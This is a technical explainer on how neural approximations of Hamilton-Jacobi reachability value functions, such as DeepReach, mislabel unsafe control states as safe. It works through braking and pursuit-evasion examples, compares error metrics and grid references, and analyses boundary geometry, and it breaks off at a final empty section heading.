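# How neural reachability approximations mislabel unsafe states as safe

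## What a learned reachability value says and how it can be wrong

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. An engineer supplies a model of how the machine moves, the limits of its controls and a description of failure. The method then computes a value function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is positive if some way of steering avoids failure, and zero or negative if no way of steering can guarantee that. The function's slope can be used to choose how to steer. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control among the method's uses.

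The standard numerical method for computing the function accurately stores it on a grid of points, which becomes too large for ordinary computers at about six state variables. For systems with more variables, researchers train neural networks to approximate the function. The approximation has errors, and the dangerous ones give a positive value to a state from which no control is guaranteed to keep the machine safe.

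### The value function and its equation

The state x of a control system is a list of numbers, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u, d) give the rate at which the state changes. The control u is what the machine's own actuators do, within limits. The disturbance d is everything else that affects the system, such as wind, errors in the model or another vehicle, and it is also limited. Some problems have no disturbance.

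The designer marks out a failure set, for instance all states in which two vehicles are less than 25 centimetres apart, and a margin function l(x) that is positive outside this set and zero or negative inside it. The usual choice for l is the signed distance to the failure set. Now fix a starting state, a number of seconds τ, and some choice of control and disturbance over those seconds. The resulting trajectory has a smallest margin:

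J = min l(x(s)) over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ

If J ≤ 0, the system entered the failure set at some point along its trajectory. The value function V(x, τ) is the J that results when the control is chosen to maximize J and the disturbance to minimize it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues also give the disturbance an advantage by letting it respond instantly to the control. Real gusts of wind don't respond to the control, but one of the possible gusts will be the worst for the chosen control, and the guarantee has to cover it.

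The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. The tube covers failure at any moment within the horizon, whereas a backward reachable set, in the strict sense, covers only failure at the final instant. The method determines whether a state lies in the tube by computing V and checking its sign. This makes it possible to use calculus, but it also means that a small error in V can reverse the answer when V is near zero.

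V solves an equation known as a variational inequality:

min{ l(x) − V, H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ } = 0, with V(x, 0) = l(x)

Here ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, and H is the Hamiltonian,

H(x, p) = max over u, min over d, of p · f(x, u, d)

With p = ∇V, this is the best rate at which the control can raise the value by moving the state, given the worst disturbance. At every state, neither entry in the curly brackets is negative and at least one is zero. The first entry keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Without that cap, a trajectory could pass through an obstacle, come out on the far side and count as safe. The second entry relates how the value changes with a longer horizon to how it changes as the state moves.

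The derived controller applies the control that attains the maximum in H, which increases the value as fast as the dynamics allow. With the exact V, it keeps every safe state safe. V has creases where its gradient does not exist, so it solves the equation in a generalised sense, as a "viscosity solution". Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the creases take up no volume under mild conditions on l.

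That tutorial and *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) write the equation in the form above. Other papers count clock time towards the end of the horizon, which flips the sign of the time derivative but doesn't change the solution.

### A vehicle braking before a wall

A vehicle at distance x from a wall approaches it at speed v. Its driver can change the speed at any rate u between −a and +a, so dx/dt = −v and dv/dt = u. The margin is the distance, l = x, and there is no disturbance. These dynamics are called the double integrator, and the problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) therefore uses the double integrator to check learned safety values.

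Under full braking the vehicle needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so over a long horizon

V = x − v²/(2a)

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, V is +5. At 24 metres, V is −1, which means the vehicle will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

The gradient of V is (1, −v/a). Substituting it into the Hamiltonian gives H = −v + max(−(v/a)·u). The gradient's speed component is negative, so the maximum is at full braking, u = −a, and H = −v + v = 0. The value no longer changes with the horizon, so ∂V/∂τ is also zero and the equation holds.

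That choice depended only on the sign of the speed component. The controller would still have braked at full force if the component had been −0.01, and it would have accelerated at full force if the component had been +0.01. Engineers call this all-or-nothing control bang-bang. It appears wherever the control enters the dynamics linearly and each actuator has its own limits. In the five-variable race car that Wang and colleagues use as their running example, the sign of one gradient component sets the acceleration and the sign of another sets the turning.

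When the horizon τ is shorter than v/a, the time needed to stop, V is x − vτ + aτ²/2. From 24 metres at 20 metres per second, V is +8 for a one-second horizon, because the vehicle cannot reach the wall that soon. It falls to −1 at 2.5 seconds and stays there for longer horizons. For horizons shorter than v/a, the derivative of V with respect to speed is −τ, so V does not depend on speed when τ is zero. A solver therefore starts from only the distance to the wall, and everything about braking has to come from solving the equation over longer horizons.

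### From grids to DeepReach

A grid solver does this node by node. It estimates slopes from differences between neighbouring points, lengthens the horizon by a small step, caps the new value at l and repeats. Suitable schemes converge to the true V as the grid spacing shrinks, so researchers treat fine-grid solutions as ground truth when they can compute them.

Grid-based solvers can seldom handle many dimensions. For the five-variable race car, Wang and colleagues used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million. Adding a sixth variable at 72 nodes would bring the count to 11 billion, and a seventh would bring it to 825 billion, which at four bytes a value takes 3.3 terabytes for a single copy of V. Refining the grid also requires more time steps, because numerical stability ties the time step to the spacing. Halving the spacing in five dimensions means 32 times as many nodes and twice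 as many steps. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on standard hardware, while *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) puts it at five. Some groups have tried seven with very coarse grids, but *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that the numerical errors accumulate quickly.

Bansal and Tomlin's own proposal was to drop the grid. A neural network takes a state and a time and returns one number, the learned value V_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Nobody has a table of correct values for a nine-variable problem, so the training cannot compare V_θ with the truth. It tests V_θ against the equation instead. At a randomly chosen state and time, software differentiates the network exactly, inserts the derivatives and computes

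| min{ l(x) − V_θ, H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂τ } |

For the true V, this expression is zero almost everywhere. Training adjusts the weights to make its absolute value small on average over the sampled points, so positive and negative errors of the same size count equally. The second entry, r = H(x, ∇V_θ) − ∂V_θ/∂τ, is the residual of the differential part.

A small loss does not guarantee that the learned function is correct. Any constant no greater than the lowest value of l satisfies the equation exactly, because all its derivatives are zero. The original method therefore added a second loss term that pulls V_θ towards l at τ = 0, the only horizon at which the correct value is known in advance.

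The network has three layers of 512 units and uses the sine function as its nonlinearity. Most networks of the time used rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear and its slope piecewise constant. This is a poor fit because the loss and the controller both use the slope. In Bansal and Tomlin's comparison, networks with rectified linear, tanh or sigmoid units had mean squared errors about ten times as large as the sine network's.

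For the first 10,000 training iterations, the network learns only the margin function at τ = 0. Over the next 100,000, the range of sampled times grows steadily from zero to the full horizon, so the network learns values at short horizons before the longer-horizon values that depend on them. Each iteration uses about 65,000 states drawn uniformly from a box in the state space. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor for a three-variable problem, 17 hours for a six-variable version and 20 hours for a nine-variable version with three vehicles. Computing time grows much faster with the number of variables when the problem is solved on a grid. Bansal and Tomlin say that prediction errors are inevitable and are an obstacle to guarantees, although the mislabelled volume in the three-variable test was only 0.43 per cent.

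The two-term loss had a weakness: the result depended on the weight given to each term, and the margin at τ = 0 was only ever approximately right. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the second term by changing what the network represents:

V_θ(x, τ) = l(x) + τ · O_θ(x, τ)

where O_θ is the raw network output. At τ = 0 the output drops out and V_θ equals l exactly, whatever the weights, a change that enlarged the verified safe set in all four of their test problems. Pre-training now has a different job. It pushes O_θ towards zero at τ = 0, so that the random initial weights do not start the process off with wild time derivatives.

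In the braking problem, the network's correct output is −v + aτ/2 up to the stopping time and −v²/(2aτ) after it. At 20 metres per second and a five-second horizon, the correct output is −5, which gives V = x − 25. If the network returns −4.6 instead, then V_θ = x − 23, and a vehicle at 24 metres gets a value of +1 instead of −1. The formula multiplies any output error by τ, so accuracy at τ = 0 does not guarantee accuracy at five seconds.

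Later versions keep most of this procedure. Some add sample values from short-horizon trajectory optimisation, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) mentions extensions to adversarial disturbances and to training without gradients.

### Wrong labels and wrong steering

The vehicle at 24 metres is a false-safe state because the network marks it safe (V_θ > 0) although it is unsafe (V ≤ 0). *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative because it counts "unsafe" as the positive class. The opposite error is a false-unsafe state, which reduces performance but does not directly hurt anyone.

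A learned value can also lead to a policy failure, which is a collision under the derived controller from a state correctly labeled safe. This can happen because the controller uses the gradient of V_θ, which can be wrong even where the value is right. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, describes the need for accurate spatial gradients as a general difficulty of continuous-time neural solvers.

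Either failure can occur without the other, as the braking problem shows. Suppose first that V_θ is two metres too high everywhere. Every state with V between −2 and 0 is then false-safe. But the gradient is unchanged, so the derived controller still brakes at full force from the start and has no policy failures. A vehicle that begins at 30 metres, for example, stops five metres short of the wall.

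Now suppose that V_θ has the correct value of +5 at 30 metres, but that the learned value increases slightly with speed there and along the path ahead. The speed component of the learned gradient at 30 metres is +0.1, while the true one is −2.5. The controller therefore accelerates at the maximum rate, and the vehicle reaches the wall at almost 30 metres per second, even though the label at 30 metres was correct.

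Measurements on trained networks also show that false-safe labels and crashes are only loosely related. Wang and colleagues reported both for their race car, taking labels from the grid solution and crashes from 100 filtered runs. They trained a network of the DeepReach family with optimised sample trajectories and calibrated it with a small safety margin. It had a false-safe rate of 0.00 per cent, but only 99.6 per cent of its runs were free of collisions. Another network, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated driving rather than on the equation, had a false-safe rate of 0.22 per cent and no collisions. The differences are small and there were too few crashes to diagnose, but the results show that one rate cannot be inferred from the other.

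Practical systems blur the distinction further, because they rarely let the derived controller drive all the time. They usually use a least-restrictive safety filter, in which an ordinary controller built for the task acts while V_θ is positive and the derived controller takes over when V_θ falls to zero. If the filter uses the network whose values are two metres too high, the ordinary controller approaches the wall at 20 metres per second and the filter intervenes at 23 metres instead of 25. The derived controller then brakes perfectly, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 5.7 metres per second. The vehicle started in a safe state with a correct label, and it crashed because it later reached a false-safe state on its route.

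The collision rate of a filtered system does not show how many collisions come from late intervention and how many from bad steering. Givens and colleagues tested filters on Air3D, a standard three-variable problem in which a pursuer tries to collide with an evader of limited turning rate. In one set of runs, they used only starting states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. Against a pursuer that always turned towards the evader, 17.8 per cent of these runs ended in collision without a filter, and 4.6 per cent did with a filter that used a DeepReach network. Late intervention and bad steering can both explain the collisions that occurred with the filter, but unsafe starting states cannot.

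### What a simulated run can prove

Simulated runs, or rollouts, are cheap in any number of dimensions, and it is tempting to use them in place of the true value. In a problem without disturbance a simple inequality settles how far that works. V is by definition the best J that any control signal can achieve, so for every controller π, good or bad,

J_π(x, τ) ≤ V(x, τ)

If a rollout stays out of the failure set, J_π is positive, so V must also be positive and the rollout's starting state is safe. One such rollout is enough to prove safety for that horizon and model, up to the time step of the simulation, regardless of where the controller came from.

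A collision is much less informative, because V can be on either side of zero when J_π ≤ 0. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops 1.4 metres short of the wall, which proves the state safe even though the margin is well below the true value of 5. A driver who brakes at 4 needs 50 metres and crashes from the same safe state. A state is unsafe only if every possible control signal leads to a collision, so one failed attempt cannot prove it unsafe.

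Lin and Bansal built a verification method on this inequality. They simulate the derived controller from many random starting states, find the highest learned value among those that lead to a collision, and count as safe only states with a learned value above that level. The derived controller also collides from any truly unsafe state, because J_π ≤ V ≤ 0, so a threshold that excludes every starting state that leads to a collision also excludes every unsafe state mislabeled as safe. With finitely many samples the guarantee becomes statistical, but the share of accepted states that are truly unsafe still cannot exceed the share from which the derived controller collides.

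This is the right count for someone about to deploy that controller, but it is only an upper bound on the number of wrong labels, and it can be a loose one. In the braking problem, a single start where the learned value is correctly +5 but its slope is wrong would raise the threshold to 5 and discard every state with less than five metres to spare, even though nearly all of them are correctly labelled.

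A disturbance also makes a successful run weaker evidence that its starting state is safe. The inequality then holds only if the disturbance is the worst case for the controller in use, but a simulation contains only the disturbance its author programmed. An evader can survive a poor pursuer when a competent one, starting from the same state, would have caught it, so its survival does not prove the state safe. In Air3D, the assurance that the starting states were safe had to come from the grid.

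If the system has no disturbance, a researcher who doubts that a collision proves a state unsafe can try other controllers from that state, and the state is safe if any of them avoids collision. If none does, the state may be unsafe, or the search may have been too weak. Proving that a state marked safe is unsafe requires the true value or an upper bound on it. For systems with few dimensions, a fine grid can supply the true value to within numerical error.

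## How false-safe states are counted against a grid solution

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proves that the unsafe states are exactly those where the viscosity solution is zero or negative. A grid solution can therefore serve as the reference for safety labels.

### How a solver builds the reference

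Many references come from level-set solvers. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a recent one that runs on a graphics processor. At each node it starts from the signed distance to the failure set. For each state variable it then estimates the slope at the node twice, once from the left (p⁻) and once from the right (p⁺). The two estimates agree where the value function is smooth and differ at a crease. For a single variable, the Lax–Friedrichs formula combines them into

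Ĥ = H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + α(p⁺ − p⁻)/2

where α is at least as large as the fastest rate at which the variable can change. The solver changes the stored value at the rate Ĥ for a short time step, during which nothing may travel more than three quarters of a cell. It then keeps the smaller of the old and new values at each node, so a collision found at a short horizon cannot disappear at a longer one.

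The last term of the formula is artificial. It keeps the computation stable, but it also smooths the creases, lowering ridges and filling in valleys. For example, suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle and can escape by turning either way. Its value, plotted against heading, has a valley at the straight-ahead direction, which the smoothing raises. A grid can therefore also overestimate safety, although the error shrinks as the nodes get closer together.

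A semi-Lagrangian solver uses short trajectories instead of slopes. From each node it tries the available controls, follows the dynamics for a time Δt, looks up the value at the end point and keeps the best one:

V(x, τ + Δt) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δt, τ) }

The end point almost never falls on a node, so the solver interpolates between the surrounding nodes, which adds a small error at every step. With either kind of solver, the grid has to enclose the whole tube, as Bansal and colleagues advise in their tutorial.

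### What the usual measures leave out

The researcher compares the network with the reference solution at every grid node, or at random states, where the reference is interpolated between nodes. A node-by-node comparison finds small regions of error if they are wider than a grid cell. Random sampling can also find narrower regions, but it needs many samples to find rare errors. If one state in 100,000 is false-safe, a million samples will contain about ten such states, while ten thousand will probably contain none. Givens and colleagues drew 395,678 random states for a six-variable version of Air3D, whose true value can be derived from the three-variable game.

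The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average of (V_θ − V)². Squaring removes the sign of the error, so a network that is 0.01 too high everywhere scores 0.0001, the same as one that is 0.01 too low everywhere, even though the first makes only false-safe errors and the second only false-unsafe ones. The average also gives a harmless error far from any obstacle as much weight as an error at the boundary.

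*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) reports a relative root-mean-square error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square true value. True values are large far from obstacles, so computing the error over a larger region of states can lower it even if the approximation is no more accurate at the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

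Other measures compare only the labels. Suppose a box contains 100,000 evenly spaced states and 8,600 of them are unsafe, about the share that Givens and colleagues give for Air3D. Network A marks 430 unsafe states as safe, Network B marks 430 safe states as unsafe, and neither makes any other mistake.

| Measure | Calculation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube volume error | wrong labels ÷ all states | 0.43% | 0.43% |
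| Intersection over union of the tubes | unsafe in both ÷ unsafe in either | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Intersection over union of the safe sets | safe in both ÷ safe in either | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Recovery | safe states marked safe ÷ safe states | 100% | 99.5% |
| False-safe rate, per state | false-safe ÷ all states | 0.43% | 0% |
| False-safe rate, per state marked safe | false-safe ÷ states marked safe | 0.47% | 0% |
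| False-safe rate, per unsafe state | false-safe ÷ unsafe states | 5.0% | 0% |

The volume error and the intersection over union are almost the same for both networks, although only network A's wrong labels could let a vehicle crash. Givens and colleagues likewise explain that their conservative network has a slightly lower intersection over union than DeepReach because the measure counts both kinds of mistake equally.

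Recovery alone is even less suitable as a safety measure, because a network that marks every state safe has a recovery of 100 per cent. For example, the comparison by Jang and Xiao (2026) in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* includes a method that computes a value for each obstacle separately and takes the smallest. This method reached a recovery of 1.000 in all nine main obstacle settings, but it marked unsafe states safe in every setting with several obstacles, and its controller collided in 1.3 per cent of runs among dead ends.

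Volume error also depends on the size of the box. If the researcher doubles the box's volume by adding only safe states, all correctly labelled, network A's volume error falls by half. Its false-safe rate per unsafe state stays at 5 per cent, so that rate is better for comparing studies that use different boxes.

None of these measures describes the shape of the errors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, therefore cut the state space into 100 two-dimensional slices and compared the learned and reference boundaries on each. They took the 95th percentile of the distances between the two boundaries on each slice and averaged it over the ten worst slices. They also counted the separate curves in each boundary.

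In a 40-variable problem with a semi-analytic reference, a DeepReach network trained with sample trajectories had the best intersection over union, 0.983. Yet its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 of the 100 slices, and 9 slices had no boundary at all. The slices fill almost none of the 40-dimensional space, so errors on them barely change the volume measures. Distance to the boundary does not show whether the learned boundary lies on the safe or the unsafe side of the true one.

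### Names and denominators

The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. Feng, and Park and Tu, treat "safe" as the positive class, so a false positive is a state wrongly marked safe. Givens and colleagues use the term for a state wrongly marked unsafe. Park and Tu also use "precision" for the share of safe states that a network marks safe, which most statisticians call recall and which false-safe states do not lower. On a three-variable pursuit game, one of their baselines had a precision of 1.0000 in this sense and an intersection over union of 0.959, which implies that about 4 per cent of the states it marked safe led to a collision.

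Park and Tu, like Feng and like Lee and colleagues, use rollouts under the learned controller instead of a grid solution to determine which states are truly safe, so their false-safe counts include policy failures.

The choice of denominator causes as much confusion as the names do. Lee and colleagues divide by the number of states marked safe. Givens and colleagues divide by the number of unsafe states. In one of their test cases, a network that marks everything unsafe has a false-positive rate of exactly 1, which confirms that each rate is a fraction of its own class. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) defines "relative volume error" as one minus the intersection over union, which would make network A's error 5 per cent instead of 0.43.

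In an extreme case reported by Feng, two cars approach a stranded vehicle from opposite sides and have to pass it without colliding. All the starting states were safe by construction, and the network marked them all safe, but 286 of 100,000 runs failed. Feng's false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that began in states marked safe, which here was 286 of 286, or 100 per cent. A competing network marked none of the starting states safe, so its false-positive rate was zero, although its controller succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of runs.

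### The first comparison, in 2020

Bansal and Tomlin tested DeepReach on Air3D when they introduced the method. In Air3D, two vehicles move at 0.75 metres per second and can turn at up to 3 radians per second. The pursuer tries to come within 0.25 metres of the evader in one second. The state has two variables for relative position and one for relative heading.

Air3D is a popular test because its solution is almost completely known. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) gives mostly explicit formulas for the boundary of the tube when the vehicles are identical. The boundary is not convex and has creases, so it is also hard for a smooth network to fit.

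DeepReach had a mean squared error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against the analytic solution. This solution covers only the boundary, where the true value is zero, so the learned value there had a root-mean-square error of about 0.014. To check the rest of the value function, Bansal and Tomlin solved the equation with a level-set solver on a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 nodes. The mean squared error against this grid solution was 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.010. The error seems to have been larger at the boundary than on average, although the grid's own error may account for part of the difference.

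They also reported a tube volume error of 0.43 per cent. They described this as "the percentage volume of unsafe states that are marked safe" but added "and vice-versa", so it also includes safe states marked unsafe and gives only an upper limit on the false-safe volume. If the percentage refers to the whole box and about 8.6 per cent of the box is unsafe, DeepReach may have marked anywhere from none to one in twenty of the unsafe states as safe.

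These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe a 2020 network trained with the two-term loss that later versions dropped, and newer studies of Air3D count the two kinds of error separately.

### How accurate the grid is

Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, checked grid solvers against known answers for two- and three-variable sets with sharp creases. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) reports a larger check in four variables, using about 24 million points on the analytic boundary. The numerical boundary was, on average, about a tenth of the grid spacing away from these points, and the error fell as the grid became finer.

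Good average accuracy does not guarantee accuracy at every state. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that at any nonzero grid spacing the computed set may be too large or too small. The known error bounds describe how fast the error shrinks. For one class of finite-difference schemes, the bound is proportional to √Δt, so halving the bound requires a time step one quarter as long. For semi-Lagrangian solvers, it is proportional to Δx/Δt, where Δx is the grid spacing. Shortening only the time step increases this bound because the solver interpolates more often.

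Grid solutions can also do badly in practice. Feng compared a four-variable grid solution with a network in a game where a vehicle avoids a person who can turn twice as fast. In 20,000 rollouts, the grid's controller failed from 1,569 starting states that the grid had marked safe, while the network's controller failed from 206 that the network had marked safe. Feng attributes the grid's higher count to numerical artefacts near sharp slopes in the value. Since the test used each method's own controller, some failures may be due to bad steering rather than a wrong label. Even so, this grid would have been a poor reference, because a network that correctly marked some of those states unsafe would have been given a false-unsafe error for each one.

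A network trained on grid solutions, as in several of the methods in Jang and Xiao's comparison, can reproduce the grid's errors. Comparing the network with the same grid will not reveal them.

### What "zero false-safe states" means

Jang and Xiao are unusually careful about their reference. They model one second of motion, without disturbance, for a Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed of 0.6 and can only steer, at up to 1.1 radians per second. A single network takes the nearby obstacles as part of its input, so it can handle new layouts without retraining. Jang and Xiao tested it on 304 scenes across twelve obstacle settings and used the grid solutions only to evaluate it.

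Their semi-Lagrangian solver uses a grid spacing of 0.011 in position, 128 headings and a time step of 0.05. A scene of the training size, 2.42 on each side, needs about six million nodes. The car travels almost three cells in one time step, which would be too far for the level-set solver described above. Jang and Xiao checked the solution by refining the grid, simulating the car to see whether its trajectories matched the computed values, and comparing the results with an independent reachability toolbox. From these checks they set a combined tolerance of 0.02, nearly two cells.

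The paper counts a state as false-safe only if the network marks it safe and its grid value is below −0.02. Because of this tolerance, states with grid values between −0.02 and 0 are not counted, even if the network marks them safe. By this count, the network had no false-safe states in the nine settings where its input had room for all the nearby obstacles.

At τ = 0 around a single disk of radius 0.2, that band is a ring covering about 0.4 per cent of a training-size scene, roughly as much as DeepReach's entire volume error in 2020. Exempting it is reasonable because the grid cannot settle the labels there, but a reported zero then means only that this grid can detect no false-safe states. In a separate test of training objectives, Jang and Xiao report a false-safe rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ "without tolerance" for one network, which is not comparable with the zeros.

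They also tested the grid solution as if it were one of the competing methods. They drew 2,000 states that it marked safe from each of eight scenes per setting and simulated its controller for one second from each state. Collisions occurred in 0.09 per cent of the runs overall and in 0.2 per cent in the worst setting. The grid solution needed a level shift between 0.014 and 0.044, depending on the setting, to pass the statistical test in Jang and Xiao's protocol, which follows Lin and Bansal's method. The network needed no shift in eight settings.

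This does not mean that the grid's labels are worse than the network's. The grid marks states safe up to the boundary, where a small steering error or a finite time step can cause a collision, while the network's training leaves a margin. Some of the grid's collisions began at values of up to 0.044, more than twice the tolerance, so bad steering is a more likely cause there than a wrong label. Because the problem has no disturbance, the collision rate is also an upper limit on the rate of wrong safe labels. Apart from sampling error, at most about 0.09 per cent of the states that the grid marks safe can be unsafe.

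The same reasoning gives evidence about the network that does not depend on the grid or its tolerance. Jang and Xiao trained three copies of the network, for a total of 48,000 runs per setting, and no run in any of the nine settings ended in a collision. For the tested scenes in any one setting, the collision rate is therefore below about 1 in 16,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The share of unsafe states among those the network marks safe cannot be higher than that, even counting states in the exempt band.

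## Wrong signs near the boundary between safe and unsafe

A small error in the learned value changes a label only where the true value is close to zero, so the resulting false-safe states lie in a thin layer along the surface V = 0. The layer's thickness depends on the size of the error and on how steeply the true value rises at the boundary.

### From an error in value to a displaced boundary

Let e = V_θ − V be the network's error at a state. A false-safe state has V ≤ 0 and V + e > 0, so its true value lies between −e and zero. To turn this into a distance, start at a point on the true boundary and move a distance t in the direction of the gradient, towards safety. The true value rises from zero to about t|∇V|, and the learned value there is about t|∇V| + e. The learned boundary is where this sum is zero:

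t ≈ −e / |∇V|

If e is positive, t is negative, so the learned boundary lies inside the unsafe set, e/|∇V| away from the true boundary. Every state between the two boundaries is unsafe but labeled safe.

Qiao (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Surface Integrals on Level Sets*, proves the same relation for probability densities, with an estimate computed from data replacing the network. The proof requires that the density's slope stay away from zero near the boundary and that the estimate match the density closely in its derivatives as well as its values.

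A patch of boundary with area dS adds a layer of volume (e/|∇V|)·dS wherever e is positive. Adding up the patches gives

false-safe volume ≈ ∫ max(e, 0) / |∇V| dS, taken over the surface V = 0

Qiao's version of this integral uses |e| instead of max(e, 0), so it counts both kinds of wrong label. Errors of opposite sign do not cancel in either version. If e is +2 along half of the boundary and −2 along the other half, the average error is zero, but the false-safe volume can be half what it would be with a constant error of +2.

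In the braking problem with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, V = x − v²/16 over a long horizon, so the boundary is the curve x = v²/16. Suppose again that V_θ is two metres too high everywhere. At 20 metres per second, the gradient of V is (1, −2.5), so the learned boundary is wrong by 2 metres at a fixed speed, or by about 2/2.5 = 0.8 metres per second at a fixed distance.

The volume here is an area, which we calculate for speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second and distances from 0 to 100 metres. A piece of the curve has length √(1 + (v/8)²)·dv. Dividing this by |∇V|, which is the same square root, and multiplying by an error of two metres gives 2·dv. The false-safe area is therefore 2 × 20 = 40, in metres times metres per second. The unsafe area is 542, so the error marks 7.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

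### Flat values at the boundary

A designer may choose any margin function with the right sign, but the choice affects how far an error moves the boundary. The braking problem, for example, could use l = x³/100 instead of l = x, since both have the same sign everywhere. Cubing preserves order, so the smallest margin along a trajectory still occurs at the same moment, and the value function becomes (x − v²/16)³/100. The exact solution still gives every state the same label.

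In an approximate solution, an error of 0.01 moves the boundary by one centimetre with the original margin but by one metre with the cubed margin. One metre is the distance whose cube, divided by 100, equals 0.01. The estimate e/|∇V| does not apply to the cubed margin because the slope at the boundary is zero. The displacement instead grows with the cube root of the error, so halving the displacement requires an error one eighth as large.

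This comparison assumes that the network makes the same error in both cases. If the designer divided l by 100 everywhere, the value and its slope would shrink by the same factor, and the boundary would be just as accurate if the training error did too. Flattening the margin only near zero is worse, because the network still has to fit large values elsewhere while the boundary depends on very small ones.

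In the extreme case, a tiny approximation error gives every state the wrong sign. Jubin (2019), in *Intrinsic volumes of sublevel sets*, gives the example of the constant functions 1/n and −1/n, which differ by only 2/n but have opposite signs everywhere. Jubin also shows that if the true function's slope has a positive lower bound near the boundary and the approximation's slope is close to the true slope, every wrong label lies within a distance of the boundary proportional to the largest error.

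Flattening the margin away from zero does not cause this harm. Jang and Xiao cap the margin at a positive constant c, which turns the value function into min(V, c). The cap preserves the function's sign everywhere and its slope at the boundary. It also makes the value independent of any obstacle farther away than c plus the distance the vehicle can travel in the remaining time, so their network needs only nearby obstacles as input.

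A weak slope can also let pieces of the boundary disappear or merge. *Asymptotic laws for the spatial distribution and the number of connected components* (2015) contains a lemma that gives a condition for ruling this out. If either |V| is greater than some α or |∇V| is greater than some β at every state, an error smaller than α cannot make a piece disappear or merge with another, and each piece stays within α/β of its old position. The lemma does not cover pieces very close to the edge of the region.

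The condition can fail in a gap between two obstacles that is slightly too narrow to pass through. The value in the middle of the gap is a little below zero and its slope there is zero, so a small positive error can create a false passage that splits one unsafe region into two.

The same ratio of error to slope applies during training. *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) derives that a small change in the weights moves a network's level set at right angles to itself, by an amount that depends on the slope. Labels can therefore flip from one training step to the next where the learned value is almost flat.

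### Corners of the unsafe set

The displacement formula assumes a smooth boundary, but many tubes have sharp edges. A state is unsafe only if every available manoeuvre fails, so the unsafe set is the overlap of the sets of states from which each manoeuvre fails. The overlap of two smooth shapes usually has sharp corners.

The unsafe set for the car that Lin and Bansal use as their running example has such a corner. The car moves like Jang and Xiao's, with a tightest turning circle of radius 0.545 metres, and must avoid a disk of radius 0.25 metres. For a fixed heading, the unsafe positions in front of the disk are those from which both the hardest left turn and the hardest right turn hit it. By elementary geometry, these positions form a pointed arch whose tip lies 0.58 metres from the centre of the disk and has an angle of 93 degrees. A car at the tip, aimed at the centre, will just graze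 the disk if it turns as hard as it can in either direction.

A network built from sine functions is smooth, and a smooth function with a nonzero slope has a smooth zero level set, so the learned boundary cannot reproduce the tip. If it follows both sides of the arch closely, it has to cut across inside the tip, and the network labels the unsafe sliver it cuts off as safe. The boundary could instead pass outside the tip, which would be conservative.

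For a right angle, the size of the sliver follows from a circle of radius ρ that touches both sides. The corner, the two points of contact and the centre of the circle form a square of area ρ². A quarter of the circle fills πρ²/4 of the square, and the rest is the sliver:

ρ² − πρ²/4 ≈ 0.21ρ²

The rounded boundary passes 0.41ρ from the tip. Rounding removes far more from sharper corners. At an angle of 30 degrees and the same radius, the sliver has an area of 2.4ρ² and the boundary passes 2.9ρ from the tip.

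If a network rounds the tip of the car's arch to a radius of 10 centimetres, the sliver it wrongly marks as safe covers 0.0019 square metres and reaches 3.7 centimetres in from the tip. The unsafe positions for one heading cover about 0.30 square metres, so the network mislabels 0.6 per cent of them through this rounding alone. The percentage is the same for every heading because the obstacle is round. The sliver contains the head-on approaches, where the car has the least room to turn away.

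A smooth boundary fills in corners that point into the unsafe set, so it has the opposite effect there and marks some safe states as unsafe. These corners occur where the unsafe regions of two obstacles meet, because a state is unsafe if either obstacle is unavoidable.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that even high-order grid schemes lose accuracy at such edges. Comparing a network with a grid can therefore miss some of the network's rounding of those edges. Feng argues that boundaries with sharp edges can overload a single network, and therefore divides the horizon into windows, each with its own network.

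### Measured rates on Air3D and Air6D

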